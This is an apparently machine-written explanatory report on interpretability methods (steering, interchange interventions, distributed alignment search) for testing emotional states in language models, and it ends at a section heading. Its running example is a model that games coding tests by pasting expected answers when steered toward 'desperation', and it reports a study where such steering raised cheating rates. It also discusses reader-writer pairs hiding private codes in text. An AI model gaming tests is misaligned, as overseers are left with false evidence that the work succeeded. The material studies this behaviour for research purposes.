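# Round-trip tests of emotional states in language models: reading a state, writing it back and checking the predicted behaviour

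## What a round-trip test does and what it is meant to show

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes many intermediate numbers. Some patterns in these numbers correlate with emotions. For example, one pattern grows stronger when the text concerns fear, and another when it concerns joy. A round-trip test checks whether such a pattern affects the model's behaviour. An experimenter decodes an emotional state from these numbers, writes it back into the model, and checks whether the model then behaves as expected for that state.

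In this report, "emotional state" means a functional pattern inside the model that represents an emotion, or good or bad valence, and that may affect what the model writes. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use "functional emotions" similarly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, and stress that these do not imply subjective experience.

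### Reading and writing activations

A language model computes in layers, each working on the results of the one before. At every layer and token position, the model holds a list of numbers called its activation or hidden state. In one of the models that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the list has 3,584 entries. The word "failed" in a prompt would have 3,584 numbers after layer 12 and a different 3,584 after layer 13.

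Layers do not overwrite each other's work. Each one adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out some rescaling) as

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP, a small network inside each layer, transforms the information at each position separately. If layer 5 adds a pattern that marks a failed test, the pattern is still in the running sum of layer outputs at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it, whether or not any later layer uses it.

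A reader is any function from an activation to an emotion label, score or description. The simplest kind is linear. It scores each label by multiplying each number in the activation by a learned weight and adding up the results, then picks the label with the highest score. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, trained linear readers on short descriptions of events that people had labelled with one of 13 emotions. In a 16-layer Llama model, the readers' accuracy climbed until about layer 10 and then levelled off.

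A simpler way to build a reader is to average the model's activations over many stories about desperate characters and subtract the average over stories about other emotions. The difference, v, is a direction in activation space. Multiplying an activation by v entry by entry and summing the products gives a score for how strongly the activation shows this pattern.

The same vector v can also serve as a writer, which maps an emotion label to a change in the activation. Steering adds v while the model runs, so the activation h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The dose is the length of αv relative to that of a typical activation, so at a dose of 0.05 the added vector is a twentieth as long as a typical activation.

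### A model stuck on a coding task

In a hypothetical example, a model has to write a function that passes a set of tests, and it has failed five times. Just before the sixth attempt, the experimenter saves the model's activation at layer 20. A reader with no access to the text receives this activation and returns the label "desperate".

Before writing the state back into the model, the experimenter records what the label implies. A desperate programmer takes shortcuts, so a model in this state should be more inclined to paste the expected answers into the function than to solve the problem.

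In a different run, the same model makes its first attempt at a similar task, and the reader returns "calm". The experimenter gives the writer the word "desperate", which the reader produced in the earlier run. The writer turns the word into a vector and adds it at layer 20. Suppose the model cheats in 3 of 100 calm runs without the addition and in 40 of 100 with it. This would complete the round trip, because writing the reader's word back into the model produced the predicted behaviour.

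The writer receives only the word, so it gets none of the other information in the saved activation, such as the programming language or the wording of the error messages. It writes the state into a calm run, where nothing in the visible text gives the model a reason to cheat. In the stuck run, the text includes five failed attempts, which could explain the cheating without an emotional state.

In a real example, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a "desperate" vector. The rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from about 5% at a steering strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1.

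### Three ways to check the loop

When researchers report that a state survived the round trip, they may mean any of three easily confused comparisons.

One round-trip test compares vectors. The reader turns an activation into a description, the writer turns the description into a new activation, and the experimenter measures how close the new activation is to the old one (reconstruction agreement). A common score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a writer that ignores the description and always returns the average activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method that uses plain English descriptions and scores about 0.6 to 0.8. They object that a good score shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it correctly describes what the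 activation does. The objection seems right, because the comparison doesn't involve the model's behaviour, so a description can be wrong about that behaviour without lowering the score.

Another is to read the state again after writing it. Done at the same place with the same linear reader, this check is close to worthless, as a line of algebra shows. Let the reader's score be w·h + b, where w is its list of weights. Adding c·w/‖w‖² to the activation raises the score by

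w · (c·w/‖w‖²) = c,

which is the amount intended. The result holds for any w whatever, including one drawn at random. Re-reading becomes informative only further along, at layers that had a chance to process the change.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran that version in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, on a model that controls a robot arm. A linear reader recovered how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). They then shifted the reading by 0.2, a fifth of the full task, at layer 0, and read the state again with a separately trained reader at each of the 17 later layers, but the shift had vanished. The robot's actions did not move towards those of the later stage either. The reader may partly explain the failure. Its output barely changed when the researchers changed the instruction from one object to another and kept the images the same,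 so it was probably tracking what the scene looked like rather than the task. A reading can correlate with progress even if later layers don't use it.

The third comparison, behavioural agreement, is between the model's behaviour and a prediction. It is the only one of the three in which the model's output counts, and it depends on fixing the prediction in advance. For example, people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in a small Gemma model that separated these two situations, even in prompts not used to build it. If that direction governed risk-taking, pushing along it and against it should move the model's bets in opposite ways. Instead, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by about 7 francs with a push one way and about 12 with an equal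 push the other way, and the median change was zero in both cases. This result doesn't match the prediction, but an experimenter looking only for "an effect on betting" could have reported one.

A prediction can also fail because the method for writing the state back does not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that attempts to steer a model towards a different answer changed its answer in none of 400 cases. The researchers had agreed to use this trial to check whether the steering worked at all, so they recorded the result as uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about the state.

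### Decodable, writable, used

The three checks bear on whether a state is decodable, writable and used. A state is decodable if a reader can recover it from the activation, and writable if putting it into the model changes behaviour. It is used if the way it varies without interference produces the model's natural behaviour.

Reconstruction agreement is evidence of decodability, because it shows that the description and the writer together preserve information about the activation. Reading again at later layers shows whether a written change lasts long enough to have effects. A writable state usually needs to last that long, but this check does not show the effects themselves. Behavioural agreement supports writability. None of the three checks establishes use, because use is a claim about the stuck run and the test wrote the state into the calm one.

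Decoding a state from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this on older, smaller networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the networks were trained only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them with the task. Past and present could still be told apart from these networks' activations about 80% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was almost the same for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with. When those started from random values instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

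An emotional state could be idle in the same way. After five failed attempts and an irritated message from a user, a model's activations will almost certainly differ from those in a cheerful conversation, and a reader will detect the difference. Barez and colleagues list other reasons a reader's success can be misleading. The reader may be detecting something that merely accompanies the emotion, such as error messages, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise.

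Neuroscientists have debated whether being able to decode information from the brain shows that the brain represents it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reject it. In one of their examples, decoders recover the direction of visual motion better from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the neurons are sensitive to motion, than from a region where most cells encode its direction. Decoder performance is evidently a poor guide to which region the brain uses to process a feature.

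Researchers disagree about what decoding shows. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats it as a simple test of whether a state carries information and whether the model can exploit it. This is defensible as a claim about what the model could do, at least when the decoder is simple, because a later layer could also extract information that a weighted sum can extract. Decoding doesn't show whether any later layer actually does so.

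A state can also be writable even when a particular reader can't decode it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports directions that steered models to the right answer more than 90% of the time, although a standard reader, which translates an activation directly into vocabulary words, produced nothing coherent from them.

Writability is much closer to use than decodability is, so it is easier to mistake for use. Shih and colleagues took two effective steering vectors, one for turning verbs into the past tense and one for translating English into Spanish. They compared the size of each vector with the size of the change that occurs naturally at the same layer when the model goes from not doing the task to doing it. The vectors were 77 and 26 times larger than the typical natural change. When scaled down to that typical size, they had very little effect. This shows that a vector can reliably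 change behaviour without recreating the state that normally produces it. It doesn't show how common this is, because only two settings were tested, both were chosen for their strong steering, and neither involved emotion.

The same researchers also built a case where an edit did change the state a model used in its computation. They trained models to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves, then altered the internal record of that state without changing the visible text. The models applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits elsewhere in the activation. When the researchers changed the move, the outcome changed to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. An equivalent test for emotions is much harder to set up because there is no such exact rule for what should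 happen next.

In the coding task, the stuck run might cheat because later layers respond directly to the log of failed attempts, which is evidence that honest solutions do not work. The "desperate" pattern would then be a by-product. The reader would still return "desperate", and a strong push along the vector could still make a calm run cheat, perhaps because that direction favours the sort of text in which people cheat. The round trip would succeed even though the state played no part in the stuck run's cheating.

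If the state can be written but the model does not use it, a push no larger than the pattern's natural rise should do little. Copying just that pattern from the stuck run into the calm one, at the strength it had in the stuck run (a form of interchange intervention), should not cause cheating in the calm run. Deleting the pattern from the stuck run should not stop the cheating. Continued cheating would be only weak evidence that the pattern is unused, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, behaviour can also survive a deletion when the model holds the same information somewhere else. If the cheating stopped, and the deletion had damaged nothing else, that would be stronger evidence that the pattern is not just a by-product.

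## How swapping states between two runs tests a causal claim

If an experimenter copies only the "desperate" pattern from the stuck run into the calm one, the calm run keeps its own text, so the text cannot explain a change in its behaviour. Deleting a concept can show whether a network uses it, but not how (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*), whereas copying a value lets the experimenter predict what the network should do next. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise way to state and check this prediction.

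### A causal model of the coding task

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. A small model for the coding task has four variables. Two describe whether the text shows many failed attempts and whether the prompt bans pasting in the expected answers. The third, E, is the emotional state, which is "desperate" after many failures and "calm" otherwise. The fourth, C, is the choice, which is to cheat if E is "desperate" and there is no ban, and to write honest code otherwise.

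In a rival causal model, C depends directly on the failed attempts and E is a by-product. Both causal models predict the same behaviour for every prompt, because E is "desperate" exactly when there are many failures, so observing the network's ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them. To do that, someone has to set E by hand. If they set E to "desperate" in a run with no failures and no ban, the original model predicts cheating and the rival predicts honest code.

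To set E by hand in a language model, the experimenter has to say where E is. An alignment does this by assigning E to some part of the network and supplying a reader, a function that translates the values of that part into values of E. For example, the part might be the layer-20 activation's score along the "desperate" vector, and the reader might return "desperate" whenever the score is above some threshold.

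The causal model is an abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if the two respond to interventions in the same way. Write N(x) for what the network does on input x, M for the causal model, and τ for the translation from network values to causal-model values. An intervention i on the network has a counterpart i* in the causal model. The requirement is that

τ(N with i, run on x) = M with i*, run on τ(x)

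for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart. On the left, the experimenter changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and makes the matching change in the causal model. The two routes have to end in the same place.

### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) observe in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. An experimenter could set the "desperate" score to 500, but if no text produces a score near 500, it is unclear which value of E that number stands for.

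An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the new value from another run. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and saves the value of the part aligned with E. The experimenter then runs the network on a base input, replaces that part's value with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. The saved value stands for whatever value the causal model gives E on the source input, such as "desperate" if the source has five failed attempts. If two inputs produce the same saved value but the causal model gives them different values of E, the alignment has failed.

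Steering has no such link to natural runs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that if interchange interventions work as predicted, the experimenter can control the network, but being able to control the network doesn't mean that interchange interventions will work as predicted. A steering vector could change a part of the activation that has the same value for every possible input, and this might change behaviour a great deal. An interchange intervention on that part would swap in an identical value and do nothing. Because the part never varies between natural runs, it cannot explain why the network cheats in some and not in others.

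Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network does what the causal model predicts. For n pairs of a base b and a source s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [N on b, with E's part taken from s = M on b, with E taken from s],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two sides agree and 0 if they don't. The table applies this to ten invented pairs. A base with a ban should produce honest code whatever E is.

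| Pair | Base run | Source run | Predicted after swap | Observed after swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm, no ban | desperate, ban | cheats | cheats | yes |
| 2 | calm, no ban | desperate, no ban | cheats | cheats | yes |
| 3 | calm, no ban | desperate, ban | cheats | honest | no |
| 4 | calm, ban | desperate, no ban | honest | honest | yes |
| 5 | calm, ban | desperate, no ban | honest | cheats | no |
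| 6 | desperate, no ban | calm, no ban | honest | honest | yes |
| 7 | desperate, no ban | calm, ban | honest | honest | yes |
| 8 | desperate, no ban | calm, no ban | honest | cheats | no |
| 9 | desperate, ban | calm, no ban | honest | honest | yes |
| 10 | calm, no ban | calm, ban | honest | honest | yes |

Seven of the ten match, so the IIA is 0.7. Whether this is good depends on what a network with no such state would score. Suppose the network follows the causal model when no state is swapped. If E is a by-product and swapping it doesn't change behaviour, 4 of the 10 predictions still come true. If the swap carries over the source's finished decision instead of its emotion, 6 come true. If the swap damages the network so that it always writes honest code, 7 come true, the same number as observed.

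Pairs 1 and 3 are more informative than the others. In both, neither run would cheat on its own, because the base run is calm and the source run has a ban on cheating. Cheating should occur only when the source's emotion is combined with the base's prompt, so none of the three alternatives predicts it. The invented network cheated in one of these two pairs, and an experimenter would want many more such pairs before drawing a conclusion.

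Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an exact match on one run is a noisy measure. The same prompt may lead to cheating in 40 runs out of 100. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of scores, in which the experimenter chooses how to compare outputs, which interventions to sample and how to summarise the results. For an emotional state, the change in the rate of cheating would often be a better measure than exact matches.

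### Learning which part to swap

Swapping the whole activation would move everything at once, including any record of the ban and the programming language. Swapping individual entries can fail for a different reason, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate with a tiny network. Its output is true only if both of its inputs are true, the same rule by which cheating requires both desperation and the absence of a ban. With inputs x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, the network computes

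h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Take the base (0, 1), which gives h = (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1), which gives h = (0.60, 1.28). Moving x₁ from source to base should turn the output to "true", since both inputs would then be 1. But replacing h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false". The swap fails even though the network answers all four possible inputs correctly.

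This happens because the network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes them across both entries. Rotating the activations back recovers (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the output is "true". The network did represent x₁ separately, but along a direction that matched neither entry.

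Distributed alignment search (DAS), proposed by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns such a rotation. The experimenter picks a site in the network and decides how many of the rotated coordinates to swap. For each pair of base and source, the experimenter uses the causal model to work out the output that the swap should produce. An optimiser then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output after the swap closer to that target. The network's weights stay fixed, so only the choice of coordinates changes.

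The researchers tried DAS on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. They hypothesised that the network first works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the two answers. The parts DAS found for these two answers had an IIA of 1.00 on the data used to train the rotation. The best result from a search over groups of individual entries was 0.60.

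In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to also learn the number of coordinates, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and was right 85% of the time. A causal model in which it checks the price against the lower bound reached an IIA of 0.90, and one in which it checks each bound separately reached 0.86. Two other causal models would also solve the task perfectly, but the one that measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range reached only 0.70, and the one that treats the range as a single unit reached only 0.72.

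DAS needs careful baselines because it trains on the predicted behaviour, so a long enough search may find a part of the network that produces the right outputs by luck. Wu and colleagues checked for this by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. At one site, the IIA for the two-bound model fell from 0.83 to 0.53. For the midpoint and single-unit models, a random rotation scored about 0.60, so their learned scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are weaker evidence than they appear. The team also ran DAS on a similar network with random weights, which could not do the task. Some sites still reached an IIA of 0.69, close to the 0.66 expected from always giving the most common answer.

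Testing the alignments on changed prompts distinguished those that fit by chance from those that reflected real structure. The alignments found in the random network scored 0% on every such check. Those found in Alpaca had an IIA of 0.95 with a new pair of bounds, 0.83 with irrelevant text in front of the question, and 0.83 when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". A learned direction for desperation should pass the same kind of check. If it was learned from coding prompts in which the model either pastes answers or doesn't, it should also predict behaviour in a different task with a different kind of shortcut.

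### A linear round trip swaps one number

A round trip with a linear reader and writer can be a small interchange intervention. Let v be a direction of length 1. The reader is r(h) = v·h, which returns one number, and the writer is w(e) = e v, which turns a number into a vector. To move the source's reading into the base, take away what the writer would produce from the base's reading and add what it would produce from the source's:

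h_new = h_b − (v·h_b) v + (v·h_s) v = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v.

For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8), h_b = (1, 2) and h_s = (3, −1).

- The base's reading is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.
- The source's reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.0.
- The difference is −1.2, and −1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.72, −0.96).
- The new activation is (1, 2) + (−0.72, −0.96) = (0.28, 1.04).

Reading the new activation along v gives 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 1.04 = 1.0, the source's value. Along the direction at right angles to v, (−0.8, 0.6), the new activation keeps the base's score of 0.4, unaffected by the source's score of −3.0. In these rotated coordinates, the base is (2.2, 0.4), the source is (1.0, −3.0) and the result is (1.0, 0.4). As in the tiny network, the swap consists of rotating, replacing one coordinate and rotating back.

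The formula applies equally when the reading is k numbers instead of one. Pîslar and colleagues write this general swap as the base plus the difference between the source's reading and the base's. The formula also allows a causal test of a reader trained only to detect an emotion. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe how to turn such a reader's weights into coordinates for an interchange intervention.

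Two common variations differ slightly from a swap. Ordinary steering adds αv with a fixed α, whatever the base's reading, so it matches a swap only if α equals the difference between the two readings. Adding 3v to the base above would give a reading of 5.2, which might be higher than any text produces. When the reader passes on a word instead of a number, as in the coding example, the writer has to use a typical score for that word, so the base receives an average "desperate" value instead of the one from the stuck run.

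The reader and writer may also use different directions, such as a trained reader's weights q and an emotion vector v. The edit h_b + (q·h_s − q·h_b) v then sets the reading to the source's value only if q·v = 1. Even if it does, the edit can change scores along directions at right angles to q, because v may not be parallel to q.

### Writing into the same run and into another

Suppose the experimenter reads the stuck run's state and writes it back into the same run. The source is then the base, so v·h_s − v·h_b = 0 and h_new = h_b. The activation doesn't change, and neither does anything the network computes from it, so behaviour is the same before and after writing for any direction v, including one chosen at random. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note a similar limit on IIA. If every source is identical to its base, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs on which the causal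 model and the unmodified network agree. A high score would then show that the causal model predicts when the network cheats, but not where E is or whether E exists.

If the writer's output instead replaces the entire activation, the network loses whatever the reader didn't record. In the example with two entries, the base (1, 2) would become 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), and its score at right angles to v would drop from 0.4 to zero. In a real network, an activation rebuilt from a single emotion score would lose nearly everything else at that position. One rebuilt from a longer code, such as a paragraph of English, might keep most of it.

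If the network behaves as before after a full replacement, the code was sufficient, meaning it carried what the later layers needed from that position. This conclusion requires some care because the experimenter usually replaces the activation at only one or a few token positions. Attention can still retrieve lost information from the others, including those that hold the text of the five failed attempts.

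A sufficient code can have the wrong labels. Imagine a reader that writes "joyful" wherever a correct one would write "desperate", and a writer that turns "joyful" into the activation for desperation. The writer undoes the reader's mistake. In symbols, if σ is any reshuffling of the labels, the reader σ(r(h)) paired with the writer w(σ⁻¹(e)) produces

w(σ⁻¹(σ(r(h)))) = w(r(h)),

which is exactly what the correctly labelled pair produces. No test that only writes the state back into its own run can tell the two pairs apart.

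Copying the state into a different run helps because the edit now changes the activations and the base run's text no longer supports the predicted behaviour. If cheating rises in the calm run after the swap, the copied part caused the rise. But the swap tests the label only if the prediction comes from the label. With the reshuffled pair, the copied activation is the same as before, so cheating rises in the same way. An experimenter who predicted that the base would act like the source would count this as a success, while one who predicted from the label "joyful" would expect no extra cheating and discover that the label is wrong.

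Editing the description tests the label in the same way within a single run. In the stuck run, the experimenter changes "desperate" to "calm" and writes the edited description back, leaving the five failures in the text. If E causes the cheating, cheating should fall. If E is a by-product, cheating should continue. If the labels were reshuffled, "calm" might insert surprise or anger, and the behaviour would probably not match the prediction for calm. The edited word must reach the network only through the writer, because if it were also in the prompt, the network could respond to the text.

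### What a high score licenses

Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% shows that the researcher has found a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only correct one. This is a strong result that steering alone cannot provide, but it applies only to the inputs, site and way of dividing up the activation that the researcher tested.

Causal abstraction sets a requirement for every value that the aligned part could take, but Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that swaps test it only for values that the network's own inputs produce. This restriction is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, where other values never occur, but it means that a high IIA doesn't predict the effect of a steering dose far above the natural range. Experimenters also test only a sample of inputs, so a high IIA on coding prompts doesn't show that the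 same part governs what the model writes to a user in distress.

Whether a test succeeds can depend on the site chosen. In Alpaca, the IIA was high at a token shortly after the price, around layer 10, fell sharply over the next four tokens, and was high again at the final token. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the network computing the result at one position and later copying it to the position where it answers. An experimenter who tested only a token in between might have concluded that Alpaca had no such variable. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent. Wu and colleagues also note that the network may hold a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate, or that the right causal model may be one nobody thought to test.

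How the activation is divided can also make the test too easy to pass. DAS allows only rotations, whereas an unrestricted map could fit almost any causal model to almost any network. Even with this limit, DAS may find a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs.

A weak hypothesis can also score perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers, and tested several hypotheses about what each of its 12 layers holds. The hypothesis that part of the layer holds the complete sum scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the network had not yet added anything. Those layers still held the three separate numbers, so a swap large enough to transfer all three also transferred the source's answer. The same problem arises with emotions if the causal model says that E alone determines the choice. Copying enough of the stuck run into the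 calm one will then produce the cheating, whatever the copied part contains. Adding the ban to the causal model makes the test stricter, because the copy must then transfer the emotion without the source's ban.

A high IIA doesn't show that a variable is named correctly, so the name needs its own test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether one word implies the other reached an IIA of 100%. The researchers then searched within the part of the activation matched to that variable and found that it split almost perfectly into a record of one word and a record of the other (IIA of 97% to 98%). That part of the activation stored the two words, and the variable's name described a conclusion drawn from them. The same kind of search found no such split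 in the network that compared pairs of objects.

A part labelled "desperate" could be a similar bundle, with the number of failed attempts in one direction and the user's irritation in another. Swapping the bundle would change the rate of cheating just as swapping a single emotional state would. To distinguish a bundle from a single state, an experimenter could search inside the part for a direction that carries only the number of failures, then use source runs in which the user is furious but nothing has failed.

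## How a loop can agree when the readout is wrong

A round trip can succeed even if the label read from the state is wrong. Sometimes the agreement follows from arithmetic alone and would appear in any network. In other cases the reader and writer share an error, or the writer changes behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses in ordinary runs. No single check detects all of these failures.

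### Reading back what was just written

Adding av to an activation h, where v is a direction of length 1, raises the reading along v by exactly a, even if v is random. For example, h = (3, 1) has a reading of 1.8 along the random direction u = (0.8, −0.6). Adding 2u produces (4.6, −0.2), which has a reading of 3.8, an increase of 2. An experimenter who had named u "desperate" would see the desperation reading rise as expected.

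The same arithmetic can make two emotions appear to cause each other. If q is another direction of length 1, adding av raises the reading along q by a(q·v). Suppose v is the direction for "afraid", q is the direction for "desperate", and q·v = 0.5. Writing fear with a = 4 then raises the desperation reading by 2 before any later layer has run. Reporting that fear made the model desperate would be a mistake, because the experimenter could have calculated this increase from the two vectors alone.

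Reading at a later layer helps less than one might expect, because the added vector stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If the experimenter adds av after layer 20 and reads along v after layer 25, the reading rises by

a + v·(change in what layers 21 to 25 add).

With a = 2, the readout would rise by 2 if later layers ignored the vector completely. A rise of 3.1 or 0.4 would show that they responded to it. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length shows whether the check would pass for any direction. At the site of writing, the readout will match the amount added just as well for random directions as for the emotion direction. Only the response of later layers, or the behaviour, can distinguish them.

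### Swapped labels

A reader can also label states wrongly and still pass a comparison of activations and behaviour. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first large in texts about danger and the second large in texts about good news. The network writes a warning if the first is larger and a celebration if the second is. A correct reader calls these states "fear" and "joy", and its writer turns "fear" into (3, 0) and "joy" into (0, 3). If we swap the two words in both the reader and the writer, the labels are wrong, but the writer still produces the same activations, so the network behaves the same way.

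| Text | Activation | Label from correct pair | Label from swapped pair | Activation both pairs write | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | (2.9, 0.2) | fear | joy | (3, 0) | warning |
| Lottery win | (0.3, 3.1) | joy | fear | (0, 3) | celebration |

Both pairs have squared reconstruction errors of 0.05 and 0.10, and every later layer receives the same numbers from either pair. As with the reshuffled labels earlier, the writer undoes the reader's mistake. The 13 emotion labels that Tak and colleagues used allow 13!, or about 6.2 billion, matched pairs of this kind. They all get the same score, and more training data cannot separate them if the score depends only on the loop.

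The theory of causal abstraction allows the same freedom. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that one can recode a system's variables in any one-to-one way, recode the interventions to match, and keep every prediction about what each intervention would do. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match between a network and a causal model also carries over to the recoded network.

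Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and suggest that the variables between them get their content from their causal role. In the example, (3, 0) is a state of fear because texts about fires produce it and warnings follow from it. They also require that a representation can be wrong. If "joy" meant only "whatever the writer turns into (3, 0)", the swapped reader could never be wrong.

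To expose the swap, the experimenter needs a meaning for "joy" that does not come from the reader or the writer. The experimenter can test the reader on texts labelled by people, and it will return "joy" for the house fire. To test the writer, the experimenter can type in "joy" and predict a celebration, but the swapped writer will produce a warning. Passing only the test on texts would not show whether the state has the effects that its name suggests.

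### Private codes

A reader that produces whole sentences can also pass information through features of the text that people ignore. Suppose its description always consists of five different words from a list of ten near-synonyms for "calm". It can choose and order them in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 ways, and a person would take every one to mean that the model is calm. A writer trained together with this reader could learn to turn each arrangement into a different activation. That is enough for 13 emotions at more than 2,000 strengths each, so the reader could encode a desperate state as "serene, placid, tranquil, peaceful, composed" and the writer could reconstruct it accurately.

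Such a code can arise without anyone intending it. If training rewards only accurate reconstruction, it rewards any wording that helps the writer, whether or not a person would understand it. An early example comes from CycleGAN, a method that can train one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. Part of its training rewards the two networks for recovering the original photograph. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) showed that the maps looked right, but the first network had hidden details of the photograph in them as a barely visible high-frequency pattern. The second network used this pattern to restore details that the map did not visibly show.

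A paragraph about an activation is in a similar position, because it has to stand for thousands of numbers. Paraphrasing the paragraph can expose a private code. The paraphrase should produce much the same activation if the writer relies on the meaning, but it will destroy the signal if the writer relies on the order of synonyms. This check could miss swapped labels, since a writer that turns "joyful" into fear may do the same with "delighted". Trained pairs sometimes produce false statements about a model's text, as a later section describes, so it matters which of these checks a pair has passed.

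### A dormant pathway

A reader can also be right about which texts are desperate while the writer changes behaviour by an unnatural route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network that shows how. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

In the coding task, let x = 1 stand for desperate and x = −1 for calm, and let a positive output mean cheating. The first unit records desperation but has no effect on the output. The second has an outgoing weight of 2 but is zero for every input, so the output depends only on the third.

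The direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) is the sum of the first two units' directions, scaled to length 1. Reading along v gives x/√2, so this reader separates desperate from calm without error. Copying its reading from the desperate run into the calm run takes four steps.

- The calm activation is (−1, 0, −1), with a reading of −1/√2.
- The desperate activation is (1, 0, 1), with a reading of 1/√2.
- The readings differ by √2, and √2 × v = (1, 1, 0).
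- The new activation is (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The calm run now cheats, although the swap did not change the third unit. The swap turned a difference in the first unit, which affects nothing, into activity in the second. Comparing this swap with others reveals the problem.

| Copied from the desperate run | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
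| First unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| First and second units | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Reading along v | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction v lies entirely within the first two units, yet copying both of them has no effect. Deletion can misleadingly suggest that v matters. Removing the reading along v from the desperate run leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, so the cheating stops. But removing both units leaves (0, 0, 1), and the cheating continues.

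Makelov and colleagues also looked for dormant pathways in GPT-2 small. In their task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something away, and has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found attention heads that signal which name is repeated, and later heads that use the signal. The team used DAS to find a direction for this signal in an MLP that sits between these heads and had seemed to contribute little. Swapping along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's average preference for the right name. Copying the MLP's entire activation instead strengthened the preference by 8%. A learned part of an activation often has a larger effect than the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes this excess largely to the training objective.

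The team then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where anything above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on later layers, which leaves plenty of room for the problem. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to it, which is somewhat reassuring for work on emotions, since most of that work reads and writes there.

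### The dispute over "illusions"

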